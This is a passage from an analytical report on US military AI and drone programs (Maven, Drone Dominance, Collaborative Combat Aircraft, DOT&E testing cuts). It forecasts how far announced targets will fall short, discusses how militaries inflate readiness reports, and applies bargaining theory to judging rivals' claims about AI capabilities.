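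### Two verdicts

CSIS makes the strongest case for Maven. It calls the system's capabilities a revolution in military intelligence and targeting, and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Gregory Allen, one of the paper's two authors, declared the first algorithms a success in 2017. He was too early about how users would receive them, but right that the project would spread.

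CSIS has good evidence for the speed. Its conclusion about judgment is weaker because it relies on the software letting people check the AI's labels, not on a measurement of how well they check. An officer described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer who does this is still formally validating every target. Probasco, however, found that soldiers in the corps switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and got developers to fix a model that had deteriorated in changing weather. Some users clearly do exercise judgment, but it is not known whether they still do so at a thousand decisions an hour.

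Manson makes the best-informed case for doubt. She accepts that Maven has made war faster, and describes it as close to the operating system of American operations. But she calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the military is still discovering. In her interview with Bateman, she argued that the public can't judge whether the Pentagon is moving too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't. She did not think the assurance that a human always makes the decision was enough. Bateman, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and now studies AI, said he was not sure how the US was using it in Iran.

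Defenders can answer that the evidence exists but is secret, and this answer has some merit. The project hired a company, MORSE Corporation, to test its algorithms continuously, so somebody has recent accuracy figures. Commanders who can see classified results have kept adopting the system, and Kraus notes that a pointed skeptic who took over NGA in 2022 was fully convinced within a few years. Insiders can misjudge a program, but they would be unlikely to spread a tool through every command if it failed most of the time at everything they needed.

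Users' enthusiasm is better evidence for the whole system than for its computer vision, since combining the data would be enough to win them over. The two verdicts on Maven are therefore compatible, because it fell short with its first users but later became widely fielded and made targeting faster. Its effect on accuracy and judgment remains unproven in public. A rival planning against the United States should assume that American headquarters can find and assign targets quickly with small staffs, at least while their networks work, but should not plan around 5,000 strikes a day. An American commander can ask for the missing numbers, broken down by terrain and compared with those of a staff working without the software: how many real targets the software misses, how many of its detections analysts reject, and how many strikes turn out to be mistakes.

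## Estimating how far a current program will fall short

Replicator, CJADC2 and Maven already have records to check, but planners often have to judge a target before its deadline. One example is the Pentagon's aim of buying more than 200,000 small attack drones by the end of 2027. Such a forecast starts with how similar programs have fared, because a program's own plan usually assumes that nothing will go wrong. The next steps are to adjust for the particulars of the program in question and to state a range with a date on which anyone can score it.

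### How similar programs have fared

For large weapons, GAO's 2026 annual assessment of 104 programs is the best starting point. Programs that have reached initial operational capability took about 11 years on average, and another 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take more than 12 years (149 months).

Even 149 months is probably too low, because the average leaves out programs that never deliver anything. The Army's M-10 Booker armored vehicle (more than seven years in development), a Navy frigate (more than five) and the Space Force's control software for GPS satellites (more than 13) were all cancelled, cut back or close to cancellation.

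Since 2018, four programs have entered the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" route to field a system without first building a prototype, and one has fully moved into production. That is a success rate of 25 percent, but with only four cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 80 percent. The figure is a reason for caution, but it is too imprecise to use in a calculation.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 200 officials, reports that the Navy had researched uncrewed systems for decades with limited success in turning them into acquisition programs. The public version gives no success rate, so it is only a reason to lower an estimate made from other evidence. Its findings date from March 2025 and predate a reorganization. That December, the Navy created an office to consolidate 47 separate programs, according to Navy Times'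 *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026).

None of these programs is much like one that buys $5,000 drones. Replicator is a closer match because it also bought cheap drones from new manufacturers on a short deadline, and it very probably missed its target. If a program buys in batches, its own first batch is even better evidence.

### What usually goes wrong

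The second step is to check which common causes of shortfall apply. Immature technology is the best documented. Nearly half the programs on the faster route began with immature technology, and GAO found that seven of the eight such programs now on the route still have it. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

Many projects run out of money in the "valley of death" between prototype and production, because a military service must fund production, usually by taking money from something else. In the Navy, robotic vessels get little because they compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. A late budget, like those that slowed Replicator, adds months of delay.

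Secure funding can also harm a program. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes officials who commit funds quickly, before they understand what their program needs, to avoid losing the money to another program. When costs rise, they tend to buy fewer systems, scale back the promised capability, or accept flawed systems years late.

Software that ties equipment together often arrives last. The Space Force spent more than $7 billion on its GPS control software before cancelling it in April 2026. As a result, satellites already in orbit can't fully use some of their most advanced functions. An estimate based only on the number of satellites would have overstated what the system could do.

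Units also need trained operators, spare parts and suitable equipment. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that fell short of soldiers' needs. It is putting them into storage, except for some it may use for testing.

Leadership turnover can undo work on all these problems. Senior Navy officials recognized for more than a decade that they had to reorganize to field robotic systems quickly, but turnover among them slowed the reorganization.

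Late budgets and parts shortages mostly delay fielding, so they require a later estimated date. Immature technology or a new leader with other priorities can end a program, so they require a wider range of possible outcomes as well as a later date.

### What Drone Dominance promised

The Drone Dominance Program buys small one-way attack drones, most of which a soldier steers using video from the drone's camera. In each of its four main rounds, military operators fly competing models in a trial called a Gauntlet, and the Pentagon orders drones from the manufacturers that score best.

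Officials have used at least three verbs for the drone target. In December 2025, Hegseth promised to "deliver" hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. West and Metz (2026), who lead the program, told senators in their testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, that they intended to "purchase" over 200,000 by January 2028. In June 2026, the Department of War described a plan to "field" more than 200,000 by 2027. Signed contracts would be enough to meet the purchase goal, but not the other two.

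The planned number of drones has also fallen. The original plan was for about 340,000 drones over two years, and TWZ's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program* reported a goal of more than 300,000 by early 2028. By February, West and Metz were giving senators the lower figure for about the same date.

Lack of money is unlikely to stop the program from reaching 200,000 drones. West and Metz had $1.1 billion to spend, which would buy 220,000 drones even at the first round's price of $5,000 each, if none of the money went to trials or training. They expect the price to fall as orders grow.

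### Planned, ordered, delivered, fielded

| Stage | Drones in the first round | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 30,000 | December 2025 |
| Ordered | 22,320 | August 25, 2026 |
| Shipped | 13,440 | August 25, 2026 |
| Delivered (shipped and accepted) | 11,440 at most | August 25, 2026 |
| Fielded | No public count | |

Officials have often said that they ordered 30,000 drones in the first round, and Travis Metz, the program manager, repeated the figure in June 2026. That month the program's public tracker showed 20,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). One of the 11 winning companies did not yet have a contract, but individual orders ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones, so a single missing order can't explain a gap of 10,000.

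The later figures come from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The Pentagon wanted half the drones delivered within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, manufacturers had shipped 60 percent of the drones ordered, or 45 percent of the number first planned. Only three of the 11 companies had finished their deliveries.

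The tracker counts a drone as delivered when the manufacturer hands it over, even if the military has not accepted it. All 2,000 drones from Ukrainian Defense Drones were still awaiting inspection, as was everything two other companies had shipped, so the military had accepted fewer than 11,440. The delay may be due to faults in the drones or only to slow paperwork.

There is no public count of units that can use the drones. Hegseth had ordered that every squad have small attack drones by September 30, the end of fiscal 2026. With at most 11,440 drones accepted five weeks before that deadline, the Pentagon would have needed a sudden rush of deliveries and training to meet the order through this program.

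A shortage of parts is the most likely cause of the delay. US law bars the military from using many Chinese components, and American and European suppliers make too few motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. SkyFall, the Ukrainian partner of the British company that won the first trial, makes a drone every 23 seconds, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). But the two companies had to redesign their drone without Chinese parts to sell it to the Pentagon.

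The shortage could get worse before it improves. The second order is nearly three times the size of the first, and West and Metz expected to tighten the rules on foreign motors and batteries for it. They had also expected the first order to strain suppliers, and intended it partly to give them a reason to expand. The Pentagon has since lent one manufacturer $800 million to produce parts, but new factories take time to build.

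In November 2026, the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones. Even if all 1,300 came from Drone Dominance, they would make up less than 1 percent of the 200,000.

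### How far the drones fly, and how much they do alone

The drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program appear to have improved quickly. Officials said that only 24 percent of drones in the first trial reached 10 kilometers, while all 11 models tested at long distance in the second reached 15. Operators flew 1,858 sorties in the second trial, with 23 models from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

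The two results are not quite comparable. Before the second trial, the Pentagon invited 49 companies to a qualifying event, which probably removed weaker models, and the second figure covers only the models chosen for the long-distance test. A model that "made it" to 15 kilometers may have done so on every flight or only once. A commander would want to know what share of flights hit a target at that distance under jamming. DroneXL (2026) reported that the second trial would include jamming and the loss of GPS, but the headline result doesn't separate those conditions.

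The June statement called the drones "artificial intelligence-enabled", which suggests more independence than the best-known example has. The Shrike 10, which won the first trial, can trail a fiber-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. An enemy can't jam the cable, so the drone can survive jamming without any AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a more autonomous variant. The operator picks a target up to a kilometer away, and the drone can steer itself to it if the link fails. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone would fly independently for about half a minute.

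This form of AI is useful because half a minute can decide whether a drone hits. But a person still has to fly the drone to the area and choose the target. West and Metz expect later trials to require features that reduce the mental load on operators. Until drones have those features, a planner should assume that each drone in the air needs one soldier's full attention, and that the number of trained pilots limits how many drones a unit can use at once.

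### A forecast that someone can score

The first order provides rates for estimating the other three. The Pentagon planned 60,000 drones for the second round and 150,000 for the fourth, which leaves about 100,000 of the original 340,000 for the third. The trials are about six months apart, so the last order should come around the end of September 2027.

| Order | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
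| First | 22,320 | 22,320 |
| Second | 44,640 | 60,000 |
| Third | 44,800 | 100,000 |
| Fourth | 0 | 22,500 |
| Shipped by December 31, 2027 | about 112,000 | about 205,000 |

In the low case, the second and third orders shrink to 74 percent of the plan, as the first did. The third trial also starts three months late, so by the deadline manufacturers have shipped only 60 percent of its drones and none from the fourth. In the high case, the second and third orders arrive in full, and manufacturers ship the fourth at the first order's early pace, about 15 percent in the first three months.

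Some of the drones shipped will still be awaiting inspection, so the forecast for drones accepted should be a little lower. A reasonable forecast gives an 80 percent chance that between 90,000 and 190,000 will be accepted by December 31, 2027, which leaves less than a 10 percent chance of 200,000 or more. These odds are judgments, but a forecaster can test such judgments by giving many 80 percent ranges and checking whether about eight in ten contain the result.

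The same evidence supports a more favorable forecast for purchases. The first three orders would total about 182,000 drones at most, so the Pentagon needs the fourth to bring the total past 200,000, and it has roughly four months to spare. It has perhaps a two in three chance of ordering that many by January 31, 2028. An official could then truthfully announce that the program had met its goal when units had received only half the drones.

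Nobody can responsibly estimate the number of drones fielded until the Pentagon reports how many units have trained pilots and supplies. A forecast should also specify in advance which drones count, because the program has added a trial for "bomber" drones that was not in the original plan.

The forecast can be checked earlier, at the end of March 2027. If manufacturers fill the second order at the same pace as the first, they will have shipped about 36,000 of its 60,000 drones by then. A much higher or lower figure would be a good reason to revise the forecast.

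### Three targets further off

The Army still has no unit-by-unit schedule after 2027 for Next Generation Command and Control, the battlefield network meant for 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no estimate of the network's lifetime cost either. Army officials reasonably wanted to learn from the first two divisions before estimating that cost, but this leaves outsiders to make their own estimates.

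The Army plans to deliver some of the equipment to four of the 15 units by the end of fiscal 2027. Officials roughly estimate that two more units a year would follow. Five years at that rate would bring the total to 14, leaving the Army one unit short even without delays.

Seven to 13 of the 15 units will probably have the complete system on September 30, 2032. In the Army's favor, much of the hardware is commercial, and three divisions and part of a fourth already have an earlier, simpler set of equipment. But equipping one division costs over $1 billion, and armored divisions will probably cost more. The deadline also falls in the next presidential term, when new leaders may prefer something else.

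The Air Force aims to field 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the service intended to have at least that many "in service by 2032", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The first aircraft are already leaving the production lines.

Funding is much further from what the target requires. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to begin buying the aircraft in 2027. It has estimated about $30 million for each, and officials say the real price is lower. If the whole request went on aircraft, it would buy about 33 at $30 million each, or 50 at $20 million. If each takes two years to get from the budget to a squadron, the budgets for 2028 to 2030 must pay for the other 450 or more, which is at least 150 a year, or three to five times the 2027 rate. Meink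 also wants 500 of another uncrewed aircraft by 2032 and tens of thousands of cheap cruise missiles by 2030, and these will compete for the same money.

The software adds a separate risk. Anduril and General Atomics build the aircraft, but other companies supply the software that flies the missions, and the Air Force is developing the ground controls in another program. When the Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, six other companies were still to compete over the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). A range of 150 to 400 aircraft in service on December 31, 2032 seems reasonable. Meink expects them to do "many of the same missions" as crewed fighters, but that needs a separate forecast, scored against a test result.

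Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, but the command has no numerical target. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target date of October 1, 2027 and noted that the Pentagon still needed legislation. A smaller team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command in the meantime.

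The calendar is a better guide here than GAO's figures on weapons, because setting up a headquarters involves no manufacturing. The target date, October 1, 2027, is the first day of fiscal 2028, when a late budget could hold up new activities. Congress also tends to pass its annual defense policy act in December, so the necessary law would have to come in an earlier bill. The command has perhaps an even chance of legally existing on the target date. If it does, the announcement will show only that it has a commander and a name. A better test, a year later, would be whether it controls its own budget and has trained units that a regional commander can use.

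### When the rules are changing

GAO's averages mostly describe programs that began under rules the Pentagon is now replacing, so supporters of the reforms can fairly argue that forecasts based on them will be too pessimistic. Drone Dominance is good evidence for this argument. The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in December 2025, and manufacturers had shipped 13,440 drones by late August, far sooner than a forecaster relying on an 11-year average would have expected. Replicator had delivered only hundreds nearly two years after its announcement.

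The earlier middle-tier route was also supposed to be faster, but GAO now sees growing evidence that it does not deliver usable systems any sooner. Forecasters should therefore adjust for a reform only after it produces results.

Drone Dominance moved far faster than Replicator but still fell behind its own schedule, because its leaders had counted on the faster process when they set that schedule. If targets become more ambitious as buying gets quicker, old programs will be a bad guide to how many years a new one needs, but they may still give a fair estimate of how much of what it promised it will deliver.

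The reforms also affect some stages more than others. They have shortened the time it takes to approve requirements and sign contracts, so forecasts for those stages should rely mostly on recent cases. They have done less to get budgets through Congress on time, motor factories built or pilots trained, so older experience still applies there. If the second Drone Dominance order arrives on schedule despite its size and the stricter rules on parts, forecasters should trust the new process much more for cheap drones, but they would still have little reason to assume that it works as well for a jet that depends on three separate programs.

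## Keeping announced capability out of a force's view of itself

A realistic forecast for the Drone Dominance Program helps commanders only if their staffs use it in planning. The announced figure of more than 200,000 drones is easier to find and is attributed to senior officials, so staffs may put it in their plans without judging whether it is realistic.

### From a speech to a retired weapon

In the invented army that announced Sandpiper, the minister's 3,000 drones first appear as an assumption in the budget. A year later, an officer writing the campaign plan sees that figure in the budget papers and assigns 1,000 of the drones to watch a river. Another official, looking for savings, sees this plan and proposes retiring the scout helicopters that watch the river now. Both rely on official documents without asking how many drones the brigades can fly. The mistake is hard to undo once the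 helicopters and their crews are gone.

The public record confirms only parts of this chain for American programs.

| Step | Closest American evidence | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| A speech becomes a budget assumption | After Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon sought about $1 billion for it over two years | Documented |
| The budget becomes an entry in a campaign plan | Admiral Paparo wants drones to create a "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait, but the war plans are secret | Inferred |
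| The plan becomes a reason to retire something or not buy it | The Air Force turned its replacement for an aging radar plane into a plan for a network, and had delivered none of it by January 2023 | The change is documented, but the reasoning is inferred |

The Air Force may soon face a similar choice about fighters, because its secretary expects uncrewed jets to fly many of the same missions as crewed ones. If it buys fewer crewed fighters for that reason, it can safely base the cut only on the number of uncrewed jets that squadrons can already use, not on the 500 it has announced for 2032.

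### Counting what is easy to count

Staffs can seldom measure what they most want to know, such as whether a brigade can find an enemy who is jamming its drones. Instead they use proxies that are easier to count, such as contracts, deliveries, certified operators, or the user accounts often quoted for Maven. A proxy can work well until somebody sets a target for it, because people can then meet the target without improving the capability it is meant to indicate.

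In *Lying to Ourselves*, a study by Wong and Gerras (2015) for the US Army War College, one captain described an antenna with a component that had its own serial number. The captain said an audit would probably have found most of the equipment the Army was supposed to have, but one "antenna" might have been a piece of plastic. Another captain described squads of nine in which everyone had to take an online course. The smartest soldier took it nine times, so the records showed nine trained soldiers where there was one. A planner who uses operators' certificates to estimate how many drones a brigade can fly could overcount in the same way.

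### Reports that nobody believes

Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with Pentagon staff. They started from a 2002 War College study, which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Commanders could not comply, and the Army rarely let them report that they hadn't, so many of their reports had to be false. Officers usually denied this at first but gave examples after about 20 minutes.

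One captain had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. A colonel described how American units rated the foreign forces they advised. Ratings fell to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green as it prepared to leave, so they followed the Americans' schedule more than the partners' ability. A program manager who takes over a troubled project and leaves after a milestone has much the same incentive to report a poor start and a good finish, though Wong and Gerras did not study such managers.

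The people receiving the reports often knew the reports were wrong. "Nobody believes the data," one Army staff officer said. This doubt protects a force only while the person reading a figure knows how units produced it. The protection may weaken as the Pentagon connects its databases. Central Command's planners now use linked systems to see where an operation would run short of supplies, and an inflated count of working trucks would make a bad plan look feasible. No public evidence shows this has happened.

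The study doesn't estimate how many reports are false, it is more than a decade old, and many of its examples concern paperwork that officers considered pointless. Officers may report more carefully on a weapon they expect to fight with. But Wong and Gerras heard similar stories from Iraq and Afghanistan, where some soldiers didn't report contacts with the enemy to avoid making the required slides. The study is good evidence that false reporting becomes routine when superiors demand the impossible and nobody checks. An AI program with an unrealistic deadline and no independent tester could easily meet both conditions.

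### Easy tests, hidden results and new goals

A demonstration can mislead without anyone lying. Safety rules may forbid a realistic attack, or the test range may be too small for a long-range weapon. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. In some cases the version tested did not represent the one units received, and in others units received a system before any operational test. Testers were also not allowed to attack some networks.

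The office had enough data to judge the combat effectiveness of 11 systems that year, and it rated four effective. Over the previous nine years it had rated 89 of 167 effective, or 53 percent. The fall may be due to chance, since a long-run rate of 53 percent would produce four or fewer successes in 11 about one time in five. The longer record is more useful to a planner. Nearly half of those systems fell short in some way, though all had been promising enough to reach an evaluation. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the test office, warn of "false confidence", in which a "flashy demo or glowing contractor report" makes a system look ready when it isn't.

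Secrecy can keep bad results from the people who need them. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. Future reports might reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use, but rivals had already had years to download the old ones. On August 17, the files were still on the site for anyone who knew the addresses, so the change mainly hindered casual readers, such as an officer in another unit or a legislator's aide. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

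Other Pentagon offices may also be publishing less. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts had urged the Pentagon to share as much about its renamed AI office, the SIO, as it once did about the CDAO.

Redefining a missed goal can hide the miss from planners. When officials began describing Replicator as a "prototype effort", they did not have to announce that the original figure was wrong, so a plan that used it could have stayed unchanged. Whenever a goal changes, planners should therefore search for every plan that cites the original, especially where, as with CJADC2, the Pentagon has no agreed measure of progress that would expose the error.

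### The test office after the cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed its tests. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that the office assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, which makes it harder for a program's managers to suppress bad news.

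On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians. Sources disagree about how many it had before. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89, CBS News reported 118, and two Democratic members of Congress gave 126 in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). By January 2026 the number had risen to 45.

The office also cut the list of programs it oversees from 265 to 173. It says it merged some entries and removed others after checking them against its criteria, so the drop in the count overstates the loss of coverage. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and the gap in support disrupted access to test data for about two months. Having fewer secure rooms made classified programs harder to oversee.

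A DOD manual (2024) on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on December 9, 2024, less than six months before the cuts. Nobody has published a measure of the cuts' effect on AI testing in particular, but there are good reasons to expect harm. AI can behave differently when its data changes, so one test before fielding isn't enough, and judging the results takes specialists. Schmidt, who approved the manual, and Guertin argue that cutting testers before automated tools are reliable could leave the Pentagon with neither. Both used to run the office they are defending, and GAO's account of lost expertise comes from people who still work there. However, the office did complete a report to the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

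Many AI programs had no guarantee of independent testing even before the cuts. The law requires the testing office to oversee the most expensive programs, but cheap drones and software often get oversight only if someone adds them to the office's list. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more programs on the Pentagon's faster middle-tier route, according to Military Times. Its staff now worry that the services could use that route to avoid some tests, and GAO has asked whether Congress should require oversight of such programs.

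Another check on military AI is also understaffed. The office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### When doubt goes too far

A force can also underrate its own systems. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's early software, but the platform is now in use at every combatant command, and a leader who still judged it by those operators' experience would badly underrate it. Schmidt and Guertin write that without rigorous testing, users may distrust AI even when it works. They add that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know.

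Hegseth argued that the test office was causing delay, writing in a memo that redundant work affected the Pentagon's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems" (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). Former officials partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing an independent check (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

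GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of testing policy, helps separate good delays from bad ones. Skipping a test that would find a fault only gets a faulty weapon to units sooner, though GAO notes that program managers often cite problems found in testing as a reason they can't deliver faster. Testing wastes time when it comes so late that engineers must rebuild something they could have changed cheaply two years earlier. Leading companies avoid this by testing repeatedly during development, and they still get complex products to market quickly. The Pentagon's policies for its two main acquisition routes largely lacked instructions for programs to involve testers early.

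How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault could do and whether the force can reverse its decision. Units can try a first batch of $5,000 drones and have the manufacturer fix the next one, so waiting a year for better evidence would probably do more harm than good. Software that could put the wrong building on a target list needs much more rigorous testing first, as does any system whose expected arrival would justify retiring another.

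The best argument for ambitious targets is the one Hicks and Sherman make for Replicator, that a reluctant bureaucracy can't easily stall a public promise. A target everybody expected to meet would have forced little change. But an army can still get the benefit of an ambitious target if it holds its program managers to 3,000 drones and has its commanders plan with the 340 they can use.

Keeping two numbers will cause friction, because a program's rivals can quote the lower one as proof of failure. Leaders can reduce the friction by explaining at the start that the planning number counts what units can use today, not what they will have by the deadline.

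### A ledger for planners

A planner can keep promises apart from usable drones with a simple ledger that follows five rules:

1. Count only what fielded units can use.
2. Record the conditions of the last test.
3. Put promises in their own column.
4. Ask users as well as program managers.
5. Date every entry.

Here is the ledger for Sandpiper on the day of its deadline, 24 months after the speech. All the entries are invented.

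| Where the drones are | Usable now | Promised | Last test | Who confirmed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battalion with combat experience | 60 | | Operations, under jamming, month 23 | Its operators, month 24 |
| Other trained units | 280 | | Army trials, no jamming, month 14 | Brigade staffs, month 24 |
| Depots and units that aren't ready | | 560 | Army trials, no jamming, month 14 | Program office and brigade staffs, month 24 |
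| On order | | 350 | None on these drones | Manufacturer, month 22 |
| Announced but not on order | | 1,750 | None | Minister's speech, month 0 |

The total on paper is still 3,000 drones, but only 340 are usable and the other 2,660 have only been promised. The last row includes 650 drones that the army ordered and then cancelled. A plan based on the old contract notice would still count them.

The program office had reported 420 drones as fielded because it counted every brigade that had received a shipment. When the planner asked users, one brigade said it had no spare batteries for its 80 drones, so the planner moved them to the promised column. Users can be mistaken too, since they see only their own unit and may be biased for or against a new system. It is better to ask them what they did with the drones last month than whether the drones are any good.

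The date should be the day somebody last saw the drones working, which may not be the date on the report. Wong and Gerras heard of companies that had to report on Wednesday so their brigade could meet a Friday deadline. Those companies described events that hadn't happened yet.

Test dates also help the planner avoid too much doubt. The 280 drones in the second row were last tested ten months ago, and their software has probably improved since then. The planner shouldn't assume either that they would survive jamming or that they would fail. A few days of trials with a jammer would settle the question and could raise the number of drones proven under jamming from 60 to as many as 340.

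The same ledger works for software if each row is a headquarters and the planner counts those that can perform a named task, such as passing a target to another service's weapon. Both versions should stay short, because each extra data request adds to the overload that Wong and Gerras blame for false reports. They also advise leaders to be satisfied when units honestly report 85 percent in some areas. If a commander reprimands the brigade that admitted it had no batteries, units will hide such shortages and the next ledger will falsely list 420 drones as usable.

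Only capability listed in the "usable now" column should justify giving up another weapon. If the army needs 200 drones that can watch the river under jamming but has evidence for only 60, it should keep the helicopters they were meant to replace.

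## Judging whether a rival is exaggerating or concealing

Planners often have to start from what a rival's leaders announce, because they can't ask the rival's brigades whether the drones have batteries, as they can with their own. To frighten an enemy, a state may announce that it has fielded an AI system whether or not it has.

### Cheap claims and costly ones

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why leaders who weigh the losses from war ever fight. Suppose two states are disputing $100. War would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side ($50 minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 gives both sides that much.

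The two states could settle their disagreement by telling each other what they know about their forces. Fearon argues that they often don't because each also wants a favorable settlement. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win a concession. It may also hide a strength that depends on surprise or that an enemy could counter if it knew about it.

Suppose Northland is deciding how much territory to take from Southland. If Northland took less whenever Southland claimed to be strong, Southland would make the claim whether or not it was true. Northland therefore learns nothing from the claim and should ignore it. A claim becomes informative only when it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker state might refuse. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders at home if they broke them. Hicks took a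 small risk of that last kind with Replicator, though classifying the target number reduced the risk.

For an AI program, a costly signal might be retiring the crewed aircraft the new system would replace. Few leaders would do that to support a bluff. But leaders can deceive themselves, as the invented army did with its scout helicopters, so retiring the aircraft is better evidence of what they believe than of what the system can do.

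Concealment can be as dangerous as bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by telling them this, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked. Such misjudgments do not always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

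### What a state loses by revealing a secret

A secret weapon brings no political benefit while rivals don't know about it, but once they do, they may find a way to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long examine how states handle this trade-off during long peacetime competitions. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated, and if the rival probably couldn't counter it. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate another danger, that the technology itself will spread.

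Applied to AI, this argument suggests that states will boast about speed and scale but hide the conditions in which their systems fail. A state can announce that a headquarters finds targets with AI without showing enemies how to fool the software, but revealing that the software fails in snow would show them. The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public but keeps its recent accuracy figures secret. A state with a weak system would have reason to do the same, so such secrecy doesn't by itself show whether a system is weak.

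A disclosure may also have a purpose other than deterrence. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that it can provoke a competitor into spending money on countermeasures to a capability it only partly understands.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Cold War analysts could learn a good deal about a missile from a distance. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced America's national intelligence estimates, was confident that the United States had detected nearly all successful Soviet tests of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). His draft briefing, in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), says analysts used these observations to estimate a missile's range, accuracy and warhead. Deployment should also have left traces. According to a once-secret history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA analyst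 calculated that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers.

AI software is hard to observe from outside because it needs no visible site such as a launch pad. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield, but not whether they choose their own targets or need a soldier to steer each one. A demonstration video doesn't settle this either, because the pilot may be off camera. Developers can also copy software to thousands of machines or replace it overnight, as they did with Maven's algorithms for Ukraine, so even an accurate report may soon be out of date.

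The owner may not know how well the software works either, and a rival has even less evidence. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned that dependable software for an advanced missile defense would be very hard to develop because it was so difficult to test realistically.

Fielding an AI system leaves some traces, because units need operators, data links, spare parts and practice. Captured drones and exercises under jamming are especially useful to an observer. A drone's processor limits what software it could have run. This evidence is better for establishing that units have a system than for estimating how often it picks the right target.

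Uncertainty about future versions makes the problem worse. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligent AI, and puts more weight on his other cause of war, that rivals can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Nobody has fielded superintelligent AI, but a milder version of the problem already exists. A government might truthfully say that its drones can't fire without a person's approval, but it could not prove that the next update would keep that rule.

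### Putting numbers on an announcement

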